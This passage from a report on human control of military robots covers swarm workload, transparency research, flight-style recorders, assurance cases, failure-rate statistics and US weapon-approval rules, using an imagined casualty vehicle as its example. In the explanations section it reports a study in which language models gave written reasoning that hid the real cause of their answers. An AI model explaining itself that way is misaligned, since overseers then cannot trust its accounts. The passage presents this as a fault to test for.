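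These results do not show that an ordinary soldier could command 100 robots in battle. Both commanders had helped develop the system and normally used it for three to eight hours a week. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and kept the network running, so the trial does not show how much staff a swarm would save. Printed tags stood in for enemies and civilians, and the tags were much easier to recognize than real people.

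The overload figure is also uncertain. Nobody could fit an eye tracker to the headset, so the visual part of the workload was estimated using a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. The program's other team took on a similar challenge at Fort Campbell, with one operator and more than 150 vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

A commander can have a manageable workload and still not know what is happening. Xu and colleagues tested this with six experienced drone pilots, who used 5, 10 and 15 drones to inspect simulated buildings. The team paused the simulation at intervals, hid the display and asked the pilots questions about the drones and the mission.

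| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (maximum 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Going from 5 to 10 drones almost doubled the work done, from about 198 points to 382, but awareness fell by a quarter. A commander who looked only at output would have missed that drop. Output rose less from 10 to 15 drones, which may be partly because the whole mission had only 532 points of work. One licensed pilot would be comfortable with 5 drones, felt that 10 was pushing it, and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

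These numbers are rough because they come from only six pilots, but they fit the OFFSET results better than they first appear to. The OFFSET commanders handled far more vehicles by giving up detailed knowledge of most of them. That may be acceptable for cheap drones photographing walls, but not for ten casualty vehicles that each carry a patient.

Another way to reduce workload is to control a swarm through a single robot. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people either controlled a swarm by remote control or used a helper robot that guided it much as a sheepdog guides a flock. Average workload on NASA-TLX's 21-point scales was 9.66 with the helper and 11.87 without it. The trials were short and game-like, so they are weak evidence about long missions.

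Swarms also change size as robots fail or arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people online short clips of 4 to 24 drones and asked which color of drone had vanished. People tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease in the number of drones than after no change. A commander who has just lost two robots may therefore not have spare attention yet. Sudden increases of eight or more drones made people less accurate. The effects were modest and the task was artificial, but it seems sensible to add robots to a mission a few at a time. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to define one manageable swarm size for every task.

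### Human Readiness Levels

Defense programs have long used nine Technology Readiness Levels to rate technical maturity. A system can score well even if its users cannot operate it. ANSI/HFES 400, an American standard from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, adds nine Human Readiness Levels. They are paraphrased here, with invented examples for the casualty vehicle.

| Level | What the team has done | Example |
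|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identified the relevant human abilities and limits | How well tired people notice alarms |
| 2 | Defined concepts and guidelines based on them | One medic should be able to run the vehicle |
| 3 | Set requirements for human performance | A gloved medic starts a mission in 90 seconds |
| 4 | Compared designs with models and tests of single tasks | Medics try two paper layouts |
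| 5 | Evaluated prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission | Medics load a dummy and enter a route |
| 6 | Demonstrated a mature design in a realistic simulation or setting | A full evacuation on a training range |
| 7 | Tested it in its operating environment, with real equipment and typical users | Ordinary medics use it on a night exercise |
| 8 | Tested and approved the finished system in mission operations with typical users | A medical unit completes its acceptance trials |
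| 9 | Used it successfully in operations while monitoring how people perform | Reviews of logs and interviews from deployments |

A program should compare its technology readiness and human readiness levels at each milestone. If a vehicle is at level 7 for technology and level 4 for human readiness, it drives well in the field, but medics have only seen drawings of the controls. The OFFSET swarm had real vehicles in a realistic town, but it would not reach human readiness level 7 because nobody commanding it in the study was a typical user.

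The people who assign the levels must judge who counts as a typical user and what counts as a successful test, and they often want the program to move forward. A rating for medics also doesn't apply to commanders, who use different parts of the system.

### How the step fails

Engineers are the easiest test participants to recruit but among the least informative. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and to step in once per run if it needed help. Novices stepped in earlier than the others, and the robot then explored no more ground than it would have alone. Experienced users improved its performance overall.

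Novices were still about as confident as experts, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 against the experts' 6.8, while people with moderate experience rated themselves only 4.2. A team that tested only its own engineers would have concluded that human supervision helps, and asking novices how confident they felt would not have corrected that conclusion. The study had only five experts. All its participants came from research institutions, so the gap between engineers and soldiers under fire could well be wider.

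Late tests fail for a different reason, which is that the design has become hard to change. Moving a switch on a sketch only means redrawing it, but once the design is final, the same change may require a new circuit board, a new safety test and a change to the contract, so managers tend to write a warning in the manual instead. Van Diggelen and colleagues call for repeated analysis, design and evaluation when designing human control, rather than a one-way sequence of stages. Secrecy and cost make it hard to borrow soldiers early, but a few medics can try out a cardboard control panel without a security clearance or a finished vehicle.

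An interface that is easy to use can also lead people to trust the system too much. A commander who can launch the casualty vehicle with one press can just as easily send it down a road it can't handle. Designers should therefore keep some steps deliberately slow, such as choosing what the vehicle does if it loses its link. People can judge a machine better when they can see and direct what it does, so good usability supports trust. But medics could rate the vehicle 90 out of 100 for usability without learning whether it detects obstacles in smoke.

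One way to check the interface is to give some testers a version of the system with a deliberately weakened obstacle detector, in a simulator or with a dummy as the patient. If they rate it as highly as the normal version and send it on the same routes, the interface is not helping them tell a good machine from a bad one.

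## Decide what the system shows, explains and records

A commander with ten seconds to approve a detour needs different information from an investigator who has months to explain a death. Designers therefore have to choose what the system shows during a mission, what it explains on request and what it stores for later. These choices determine the system's transparency, which is how far people can find out what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen.

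### Three kinds of information

Military researchers often start from a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The model sorts what a machine can tell its operator into three levels. These are based on engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people notice what is around them, understand what it means and anticipate what comes next. The table applies the levels to one change of route by the casualty vehicle, with invented details.

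| Level | What it covers | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the machine is doing: its state, goal and planned action | "Leaving the planned route at marker 6. Taking the eastern track and rejoining at marker 8." |
| 2 | Why: its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "A fallen tree blocks the route. The eastern track is the shortest way around it that stays under cover." |
| 3 | What it expects, and how sure it is | "Expected delay 4 minutes, possibly up to 9. Chance of getting stuck about 5 percent. Ground beyond the stream not yet seen." |

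A display does not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. That sounds right for a commander under fire, but nobody had tested it when Bhaskara reviewed the research for the Australian defense department in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (2017).

The reasons are most useful when the commander has information the machine lacks. For example, a commander who knows that enemy observers have left the area can read the second message and tell the vehicle it no longer needs to stay under cover. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model to include such replies, so that information flows in both directions.

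Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust. If a display reveals that a machine is unreliable, people should trust it less. A better measure of success is whether people accept the machine's good advice and reject its bad advice. Even correctly rejecting a vehicle's proposed route is not enough if the commander then picks a worse one.

### What the experiments found

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an influential early test of the model. College students acted as operators, sending a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on missions to defend a base. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and a second as a backup. Its recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's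 intent.

Each student completed eight missions with only the plan, eight with the plan and the software's reasons, and eight with the plan, the reasons and notes on uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." The table uses the rates Bhaskara reports. The last row shows those rates weighted by how often the software was right.

| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
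|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation when it was right | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected it when it was wrong | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Correct decisions overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |

Students who saw only the plan did little better than the 62.5 percent correct decisions that accepting every recommendation would have produced. The notes on uncertainty mainly helped students reject bad advice. Neither response time nor workload increased.

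The results are impressive, but the conditions were favorable. The explanations were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, and no army can count on that. The software also erred in three missions out of eight, which keeps people alert in a way that one error in a thousand would not. When other researchers repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen, people again performed best with the most information but took longer to respond.

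Later experiments found that a small extra detail can undo the benefit. In one experiment in the 2018 paper, people guided a simulated convoy while software suggested route changes. They were less likely to accept bad suggestions when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When it also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"), performance fell back to about where it had been with no reason, perhaps because people did not know what to make of an hour-old report of fog. Yet the people who saw the report's age reported more trust than those who saw only the reason.

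A greater worry for commanders is that a more detailed display can make people more inclined to agree with a system without helping them catch its errors. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 missions with the help of software that was right 75 percent of the time. More detail helped them accept good advice, decide faster and feel less burdened, and it made them more inclined to agree overall. It did not help them reject bad advice, although the errors were visible on the screen to anyone who checked.

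Khanna, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern among 257 medical students making diagnoses. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the explanations do more good than harm when the AI is right more than about 52 percent of the time. If following bad advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting good advice, that threshold rises to about 91 percent. The exact figures will not apply to vehicles, but a team can do the same calculation with its own.

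Reviewers disagree about the average effect of transparency. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that it improves performance. The 2025 study *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, but also greater dependence on the automation. Some disagreement is to be expected, because "transparency" in these experiments can mean anything from a colored bar to a paragraph of text.

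More recent work is more practical for designers. *Transparent systems, opaque results* also reports two new experiments, in which telling people before the task which factors the software considers improved their performance, but showing confidence estimates during the task did not. This helps armies, because an explanation given in training takes no time in battle. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting people choose how much information to see made their decisions no more accurate than a fixed setting did. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues report an experiment in which extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

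Most of these participants were students at a desk, but van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret a collision-avoidance system. The navigators understood the situation better when the system was more transparent, and their workload did not increase.

A sensible starting point for the casualty vehicle is to show the action, one short reason and the expected delay, with the rest a button press away. The team should then test the display by including some wrong recommendations and counting how many the medics catch.

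### How explanations mislead

An explanation can increase trust before anyone knows whether it is true. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people went on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. They had all learned a route across a bridge, but the robot left the route and headed toward a riverbed. Half of the participants heard no explanation, while the others heard that the robot had found a faster route because the river had dried up. Right after the turn, those who had heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale.

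In half of the missions the robot's reason was wrong, because the riverbed still held quicksand and the team arrived too late. Trust then fell by about the same amount whether or not the robot had explained itself, so people still tended to trust the robot that gave a wrong explanation more than the one that gave none. Kox and colleagues see explanations as a useful buffer against needless loss of trust. That buffer helps when the detour is sound, but it also preserves trust in a robot that gives a wrong reason for driving into quicksand.

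An explanation can also give the wrong cause for a decision. When Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always "(A)", the models began to favor "(A)" on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. A vehicle that uses a language model to explain its route planner's choices could have the same fault. If the explanation attributes a detour to a fallen tree, engineers can remove the tree in a simulator and run the route again. If the vehicle still takes the detour, the tree was not the reason.

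More detail also takes longer to read. The three messages in the first table contain 57 words, which take about 14 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If a commander supervises ten vehicles and each changes its route every five minutes, reading all three messages for every change takes nearly half of the commander's time.

An enemy may also read the explanations a vehicle sends. Someone who learns that the vehicle avoids fallen trees and prefers covered tracks can cut down a tree and wait beside the covered track. Messages about uncertainty are especially useful to an enemy because they reveal what the sensors cannot see. Encryption reduces the risk, but a radio signal can give away the vehicle's position even if nobody can decode it. A vehicle near the enemy might therefore send only a short code for each reason and store the full explanation on board.

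### A vehicle that seems fond of its sergeant

People also draw conclusions from how a machine moves and sounds. Suppose the casualty vehicle always parks next to the same sergeant because she carries the strongest radio beacon, and it turns its camera when she speaks. The platoon may decide that the vehicle is fond of her and would never leave her behind, even though it will drive off without her if the beacon's battery dies.

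*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on research by Malle and Ullman that separates trust in performance (that a system is capable and reliable) from moral trust (that it is sincere and ethical). In these terms, the mistake is to give the vehicle moral trust because its behavior looks like affection, when the vehicle provides no grounds for that trust. Speech can also invite moral trust. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, participants rated the talking robot higher for integrity, on a scale that included honesty, although every sentence it spoke was a fixed recording.

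Soldiers can grow attached to machines that look nothing like people. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US bomb-disposal specialists, some of whom had named their robots and felt anger or sadness when they lost one. The specialists said these feelings did not affect their decisions. That may be true, but people are poor judges of such influences, and a soldier who takes a risk to save a robot defeats its purpose of keeping soldiers out of danger.

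Some human-like features are useful. A spoken warning reaches a medic whose eyes and hands are busy. Wood goes further and wants soldiers eventually to regard autonomous systems as collaborators rather than artifacts, starting from the relationship between a handler and a dog. The comparison is useful because a good handler learns a dog's limits through long practice. But a dog's loyalty is real, and a soldier who expects the same from a vehicle will misjudge what it does when the beacon fails. Designers can keep the voice without encouraging affection by using plain status messages, giving the vehicle no pet name, and showing medics in training why it follows a particular person.

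### IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021 whose working group Alan Winfield chaired, defines levels of transparency for five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, certifiers and auditors, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each audience has a separate scale, from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5. A system either meets the requirement for a level or does not, so a buyer can put a level in a contract and a tester can check it.

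The buyer chooses a target level for each audience according to what could go wrong, because the standard does not prescribe one level for every system. The table gives a paraphrase of the scale for users and scores for an imagined version of the casualty vehicle.

| Level | What the user gets | Casualty vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A guide to how the system works, with example situations | Yes, a printed guide |
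| 2 | Interactive training material | Yes, a simulator |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did | Yes, a "why?" button |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | No |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user and the situation | No |

The vehicle scores 3 for users. Level 4 would be worth adding because a commander could ask before departure what the vehicle will do if its radio fails. Level 5 is harder to justify because the experiments give little reason to think that a tired medic would benefit from continuous explanations. A higher score therefore does not always mean a better design.

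The scale for investigators runs from basic records, through dedicated recorders, to recorded reasons and tools for reconstructing events. If the vehicle logs its position, speed and commands in the manufacturer's own format, but not why it chose a route, it would score around 2. An investigator could establish that it turned east at 14:02 but not whether it had detected the tree, and would need the manufacturer's help to read the file. An average transparency score would hide that the vehicle is more transparent to its medics than to its investigators.

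### What the recorder must store

Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modeled on an aircraft's flight recorder. For a military vehicle, a useful record would contain:

- what the sensors detected, and how the software classified it
- each decision, with the options it rejected and the reason
- the commands sent to the motors, brakes and any weapon
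- the commander's orders and limits, including later changes
- what the operator's screen showed, and what the operator did
- faults, lost links and the exact version of the software

Project teams easily forget to record the operator's screen. Without that recording, an investigator may learn that the vehicle sent a warning but not whether it appeared on the screen. Recording the software version lets engineers rerun the stored sensor data through the same version and see whether it makes the same decision. They can then change one thing in the data, such as a shadow across the track, to find out what caused the decision.

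The clocks have to agree as well. If the vehicle's clock and the commander's differ by two seconds, nobody can tell whether an order to halt came one second before an accident or one second after.

Storage rarely limits what a system can record. Four cameras at 5 megabits a second each produce 9 gigabytes an hour, or 216 gigabytes a day. A log of decisions at one kilobyte a second takes less than 0.1 gigabytes a day. The vehicle could keep the log for months and overwrite the video every few days unless something goes wrong.

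Recorders used in war raise problems that airline recorders do not. An enemy who captures one may learn the unit's routes and the vehicle's weaknesses, so the data need encryption, and the key should not be on the vehicle. The recorder may also burn with the vehicle, so it should send short summaries whenever the link allows. The casualty vehicle's recorder holds medical data, so there should be limits on who may read it and for how long. Someone other than the manufacturer and the unit also needs access, since both have an interest in what the record shows.

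### Who answers for harm

A good record can show what happened, but some philosophers think nobody may be responsible for it. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that we hold people responsible for what they could control and foresee. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict, so blaming either would be unfair. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He argued that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, neither the programmer nor the commander chose them, and punishing the machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

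The usual reply is that there is always a chain of human decisions, because people designed, tested and approved the machine, wrote the order and sent it out. Wood argues that treating people as handlers makes these lines of responsibility clear and traceable. A handler who releases a dog into a crowd cannot be excused by saying that nobody could have known whom it would bite. On this view, people knew the machine was unpredictable when they chose to use it. Military doctrine is stricter and holds commanders responsible for the mission even when they are not personally at fault.

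The reply works for accountability, meaning the duty to explain, to make amends and perhaps to resign, but it is weaker for blame. If twenty people each made a reasonable decision and a villager still died, the chain identifies all twenty without showing that any of them did wrong. Criminal courts usually require intent or at least recklessness, and doctrine cannot supply either. Some harm in war has always lacked a culprit, so an accident without one does not always mean that a machine has created a new kind of gap. The greater danger is that an organization will arrange its work so that nobody knows enough to be at fault. Recording who accepted which risk, and on what evidence, makes that harder.

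Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even if others are also at fault and the operator had little control. She calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving a confused crew to fly the plane by hand.

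Records can help establish what went wrong, but they don't determine who is held responsible. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's data showed that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. A camera inside the car showed that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The board criticized both the driver and Uber's safety management. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver, who was plainly at fault, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was the only person convicted.

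Ordinary logs make this outcome more likely, because they record a button press to the millisecond but not the meeting where managers decided to remove a safeguard. An army can fill this gap by keeping the design records, such as the value register and the signed approvals, with the mission data. Investigators should also ask whether the operator had a real chance to prevent the harm. If the screen showed 57 words of explanation and allowed five seconds for a veto, the operator could not have read the explanation in time, and whoever set that time limit is mainly responsible for that.

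## Test the system and get it approved

Testers try to find a system's faults before they cause an accident. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose. Suppose the specification requires a casualty vehicle to send its warning within 30 seconds in 95 percent of trials. A vehicle that does this passes verification on that requirement, but it fails validation if medics cannot hear the receiver over artillery, which the specification did not account for.

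An approving authority then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Test reports alone are a poor basis for that decision because they do not show whether anyone tested the right things.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim, usually that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The claim has to specify that use. For example, it might be that the casualty vehicle, running software version 4, can carry one patient along a surveyed corridor, on dry ground, at up to 10 meters a second, with acceptable risk to the patient and bystanders. The table sketches the argument for this claim, using invented evidence.

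| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stays in its corridor | 3,000 trials without a serious breach, plus separate tests of the run-time monitor | Stronger jamming than the testers could produce |
| It does not hit people | Trials with dummies that stand, crouch and lie down | People under camouflage nets |
| The medic learns when the patient gets worse | Warnings timed from the sensor to the medic's reply | Patients in shock, whose oxygen readings are unreliable |
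| Users can cope with a lost link | A night exercise with ordinary medics | A soldier who takes over without training |

The last column is the most useful to a commander. The approving authority can accept a doubt, ask for more evidence, or narrow the main claim, for example by excluding routes through positions where soldiers sleep under nets.

A written safety argument can still be flawed. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case contained many errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A program can guard against this by hiring an outside team to look for flaws in the case, provided the team can see the raw test data.

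### The arithmetic of rare failures

If the vehicle's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a serious failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent, which is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 clean trials, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the vehicle fails less than once in 100 journeys. To show fewer than one failure in 1,000, they need about 3,000 clean trials. If the vehicle fails once, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

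Vehicles that exceed the requirement often fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the allowed rate, has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. One with a tenth of the allowed rate still has a 26 percent chance.

Road trials alone are impractical for measuring very rare events. Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers did. The casualty vehicle's target is much easier to test. Ten vehicles each running ten trials a day would finish 3,000 trials in a month.

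However, the trials have to be independent. If testers drive the same 30 tracks 100 times each, and the vehicle's faults depend only on the track, the 3,000 runs count as 30 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10 percent, 100 times the reported figure.

Trial results are also less reliable when missions cross terrain that the trials did not include. Suppose all the trials were on dry ground, 10 percent of real missions cross snow, and the vehicle fails on one snow mission in 20. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 200, even if it never fails elsewhere.

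The formula only works if missions resemble the trials. Snow can make them differ, but an enemy is worse because he can deliberately create the conditions that make the vehicle fail. Suppose a reflective sheet on the track makes the vehicle stop, and one ordinary journey in 10,000 passes something similar. The testers have a 74 percent chance of never seeing the fault in 3,000 trials, but an enemy who discovers it can put a sheet on every track. Programs therefore also need a hostile test team with the time and freedom to make the vehicle fail. The team's work produces a list of weaknesses but doesn't provide a failure rate.

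After a software update, earlier test results may no longer apply to the vehicle. Engineers usually test the part they changed and rerun some older trials. This works reasonably well for conventional software, but retraining a neural network on snow may also change how it drives on dry ground. Keeping a simple run-time monitor separate from the planner helps, because engineers can update the planner without changing the monitor, and most of their evidence about the monitor remains valid.

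### Simulation and service

A simulator can run 3,000 journeys overnight, but the upper bound then applies only to simulated journeys. Testers can check how well the results apply to real journeys by repeating a few hundred real ones in the simulator and comparing where the vehicle slowed, stopped and failed. If it got stuck in mud on the range but never in the simulator, the simulator models mud incorrectly.

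Simulation is better for finding failures than for proving there are none. Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated traffic around a self-driving car to behave dangerously at critical moments, which made their evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Military testers could do the same with simulated jammers and fallen trees, then reproduce the worst cases on a test range, but they would still miss any danger that nobody had put in the simulator.

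Monitoring vehicles in service covers some of what tests on the range and in the simulator leave out. A fleet of 40 vehicles making two journeys a day completes 3,000 journeys in about 38 days, under real operating conditions. But the first patients bear the risk of any remaining faults, and a busy unit may not report a near miss. So it makes sense to carry supplies first, then lightly wounded soldiers who can climb out, and unconscious patients last.

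### Testing the people and the machine together

*Human-centered Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (2024), by Helmer and colleagues, argues that testers should treat people as part of the system. If the vehicle delivers 95 percent of its warnings on time and medics notice 80 percent of those, the patient benefits from only 76 percent, but a report on the vehicle alone would give the figure as 95 percent. The paper recommends involving users throughout the system's life, including after deployment, but it does not report an experiment. Hepworth, who also led the chapter on meaningful human command, is one of its authors.

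Its main practical difficulty is the number of trials. If 30 medics share 3,000 trials, each does 100, and by the tenth they know the vehicle far better than a newcomer in the field would. A more workable plan is to run the vehicle thousands of times without medics and use them only for a few dozen demanding trials. For some of these, the medics should have gone a night without sleep. Others should include a planted fault, such as a false position, and testers should time how quickly the medics recover.

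Helmer and colleagues also want testers to explain the results to the people who will rely on them. A commander does not need the full assurance case, but could use a card that reads "3,000 journeys on dry ground without a serious failure; never tested in snow".

### Scoring ethical performance

In 2024, DARPA started a program called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) to measure how ethically a machine behaves, which ordinary trials leave out. Its contractors develop benchmarks that rate how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous system handles it. One contractor, CoVar, planned to turn scenarios and the commander's intent into networks of linked facts and calculate an "ethical challenge" rating from them. The announcements describe plans and include no test results, so they don't show that such ratings match the judgment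 of experienced officers.

An older DARPA program, In the Moment, deals with decisions on which experts disagree. In one of the published experiments it led to, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 medical triage scenarios covering six attributes of decision-makers, including fairness and how much a patient's own conduct should count. They showed that instructions could shift a language model's choices toward a given attribute. The models they used are now old, but the approach suits the casualty vehicle because a unit could use it to check whether the software follows the priorities its commander approved.

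A test score can't determine which priorities the commander should approve, because it measures agreement with answers that somebody chose. If experts split 60 to 40 on a scenario, the scorer has to side with one group or accept both answers. Averages can also hide serious failures. A vehicle could handle 98 out of 100 scenarios correctly and drive over a civilian in the other two.

This objection is a good one against approving a system because of its score, but a weaker one against using scores at all. Some cases have a settled answer. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded person before another, so testers can change a patient's nationality in a scenario and check that the vehicle's choice stays the same. If it changes, the vehicle should fail, whatever its average score. A low score can also show that an update has damaged something.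 For the disputed cases, the list of decisions is the useful result, because a commander can read and reject them.

### Directive 3000.09

Who approves a system depends on whether it is a weapon. The casualty vehicle is unarmed, so it falls outside Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons. It would go through ordinary procurement, where the military safety standard MIL-STD-882E requires each hazard to be ranked by severity and probability, and higher risks to be accepted by more senior officials.

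A US Department of Defense directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the omission was deliberate, and American diplomats explained it in 2016 by saying that the right level depends on the circumstances. An officer can exercise this judgment before launch and need not watch every shot.

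The testing rules are more concrete. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for unanticipated behavior. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for input. "Failure" includes jamming, decoys and human error as well as broken parts, so a contractor cannot pass a test by attributing a failure to the operator. After the first operational tests, engineers must check that later changes have not damaged critical safety features. They must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly, although each correction makes some earlier test evidence out of date.

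The interface has to show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the weapon will perform. It must also report the weapon's status and give clear steps for switching functions on and off. Testers could check most of this by running the trials described above with weapon crews instead of medics.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The first review covers the design, the plans for testing and the risks to anyone who is not a target. By the second review, the program must have shown that people can use the weapon with proper judgment, and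 must have a system for monitoring it in service. The table applies the exemptions to some examples.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A missile that attacks only the tank an operator picked | No, it is semi-autonomous |
| A supervised gun on a crewed ship that shoots down incoming missiles | No, it defends a crewed vessel |
| A supervised gun on a deployed driverless truck that shoots down drones | No, it defends the truck against objects |
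| A device that disables drones' electronics without lethal or physical force | No |
| The truck's gun, if it may select soldiers as targets | Yes |
| A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Yes |

A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets also sends it back for review. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing rules.

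The exemption for defensive weapons is the most questionable one. In 2003, Patriot air-defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later noted that crews were using a largely automatic system, designed for heavy missile attacks, in a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A supervised defensive system like this would probably be exempt from senior review today. The exemption is practical because armed forces have used such weapons for decades and need them quickly, but long use did not make the Patriot safe among so many friendly aircraft.

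Michael Horowitz, whose office led the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Many people wrongly believe that it bans some weapons, and Lawfare finds this misperception even inside the department. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the department is serious about having a process but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the process is in practice.

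The directive also covers only weapons, and some errors begin earlier, in the data used to choose targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a mistaken American strike on a girls' school in Iran. Data that was reportedly outdated had labeled the school a military facility. Whatever part AI played in that attack, testing a missile's accuracy would not catch this kind of error.

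The Pentagon's manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, fills part of the gap. It covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including those that are not weapons. In operational testing, typical users operate the complete system under realistic conditions, so it comes closer to validation than a contractor's laboratory results do. A companion manual, 5000.102, covers the validation of models and simulations used in such tests.

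### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of a Geneva protocol requires Australia and other members to check that new weapons are lawful. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires such reviews. Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding.

Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets. For an autonomous weapon, the last answer depends on test data. If the software mistakes one tractor in 50 for an armored vehicle, a lawyer might approve the weapon for use at sea or in empty desert but not over farmland. Testers and lawyers therefore need to agree early on what to measure.

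The review covers the weapon's expected use, so the commander still has to judge each attack. The review also assumes that the weapon won't change much afterward. The American directive requires legal reviews of modifications, but lawyers would have little time to review a model that engineers retrain every month, and software that keeps learning in the field could change before they finished.

### The revision of the American rules

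The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to revise the directive. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites surging demand as a reason to speed up AI adoption. The pressure to move quickly has grown since. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new four-star command for drones and robots to reach its first stage of readiness by October 1, 2027.

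Critics of early use often underrate the case for it. Suppose a casualty vehicle could carry 50 patients a month and lower each one's risk of death by 5 percentage points. Delaying it six months for more testing would then mean 15 more deaths. If the tests revealed a fault that kills 2 percent of patients, fixing it would save about one life a month from then on, but careful monitoring in service might reveal the same fault within a few months. For an unarmed vehicle with willing users, early use in stages could well be the better choice. The case is weaker for a weapon, because the people it kills by mistake get no benefit from its early arrival and an enemy can trigger a fault on purpose.

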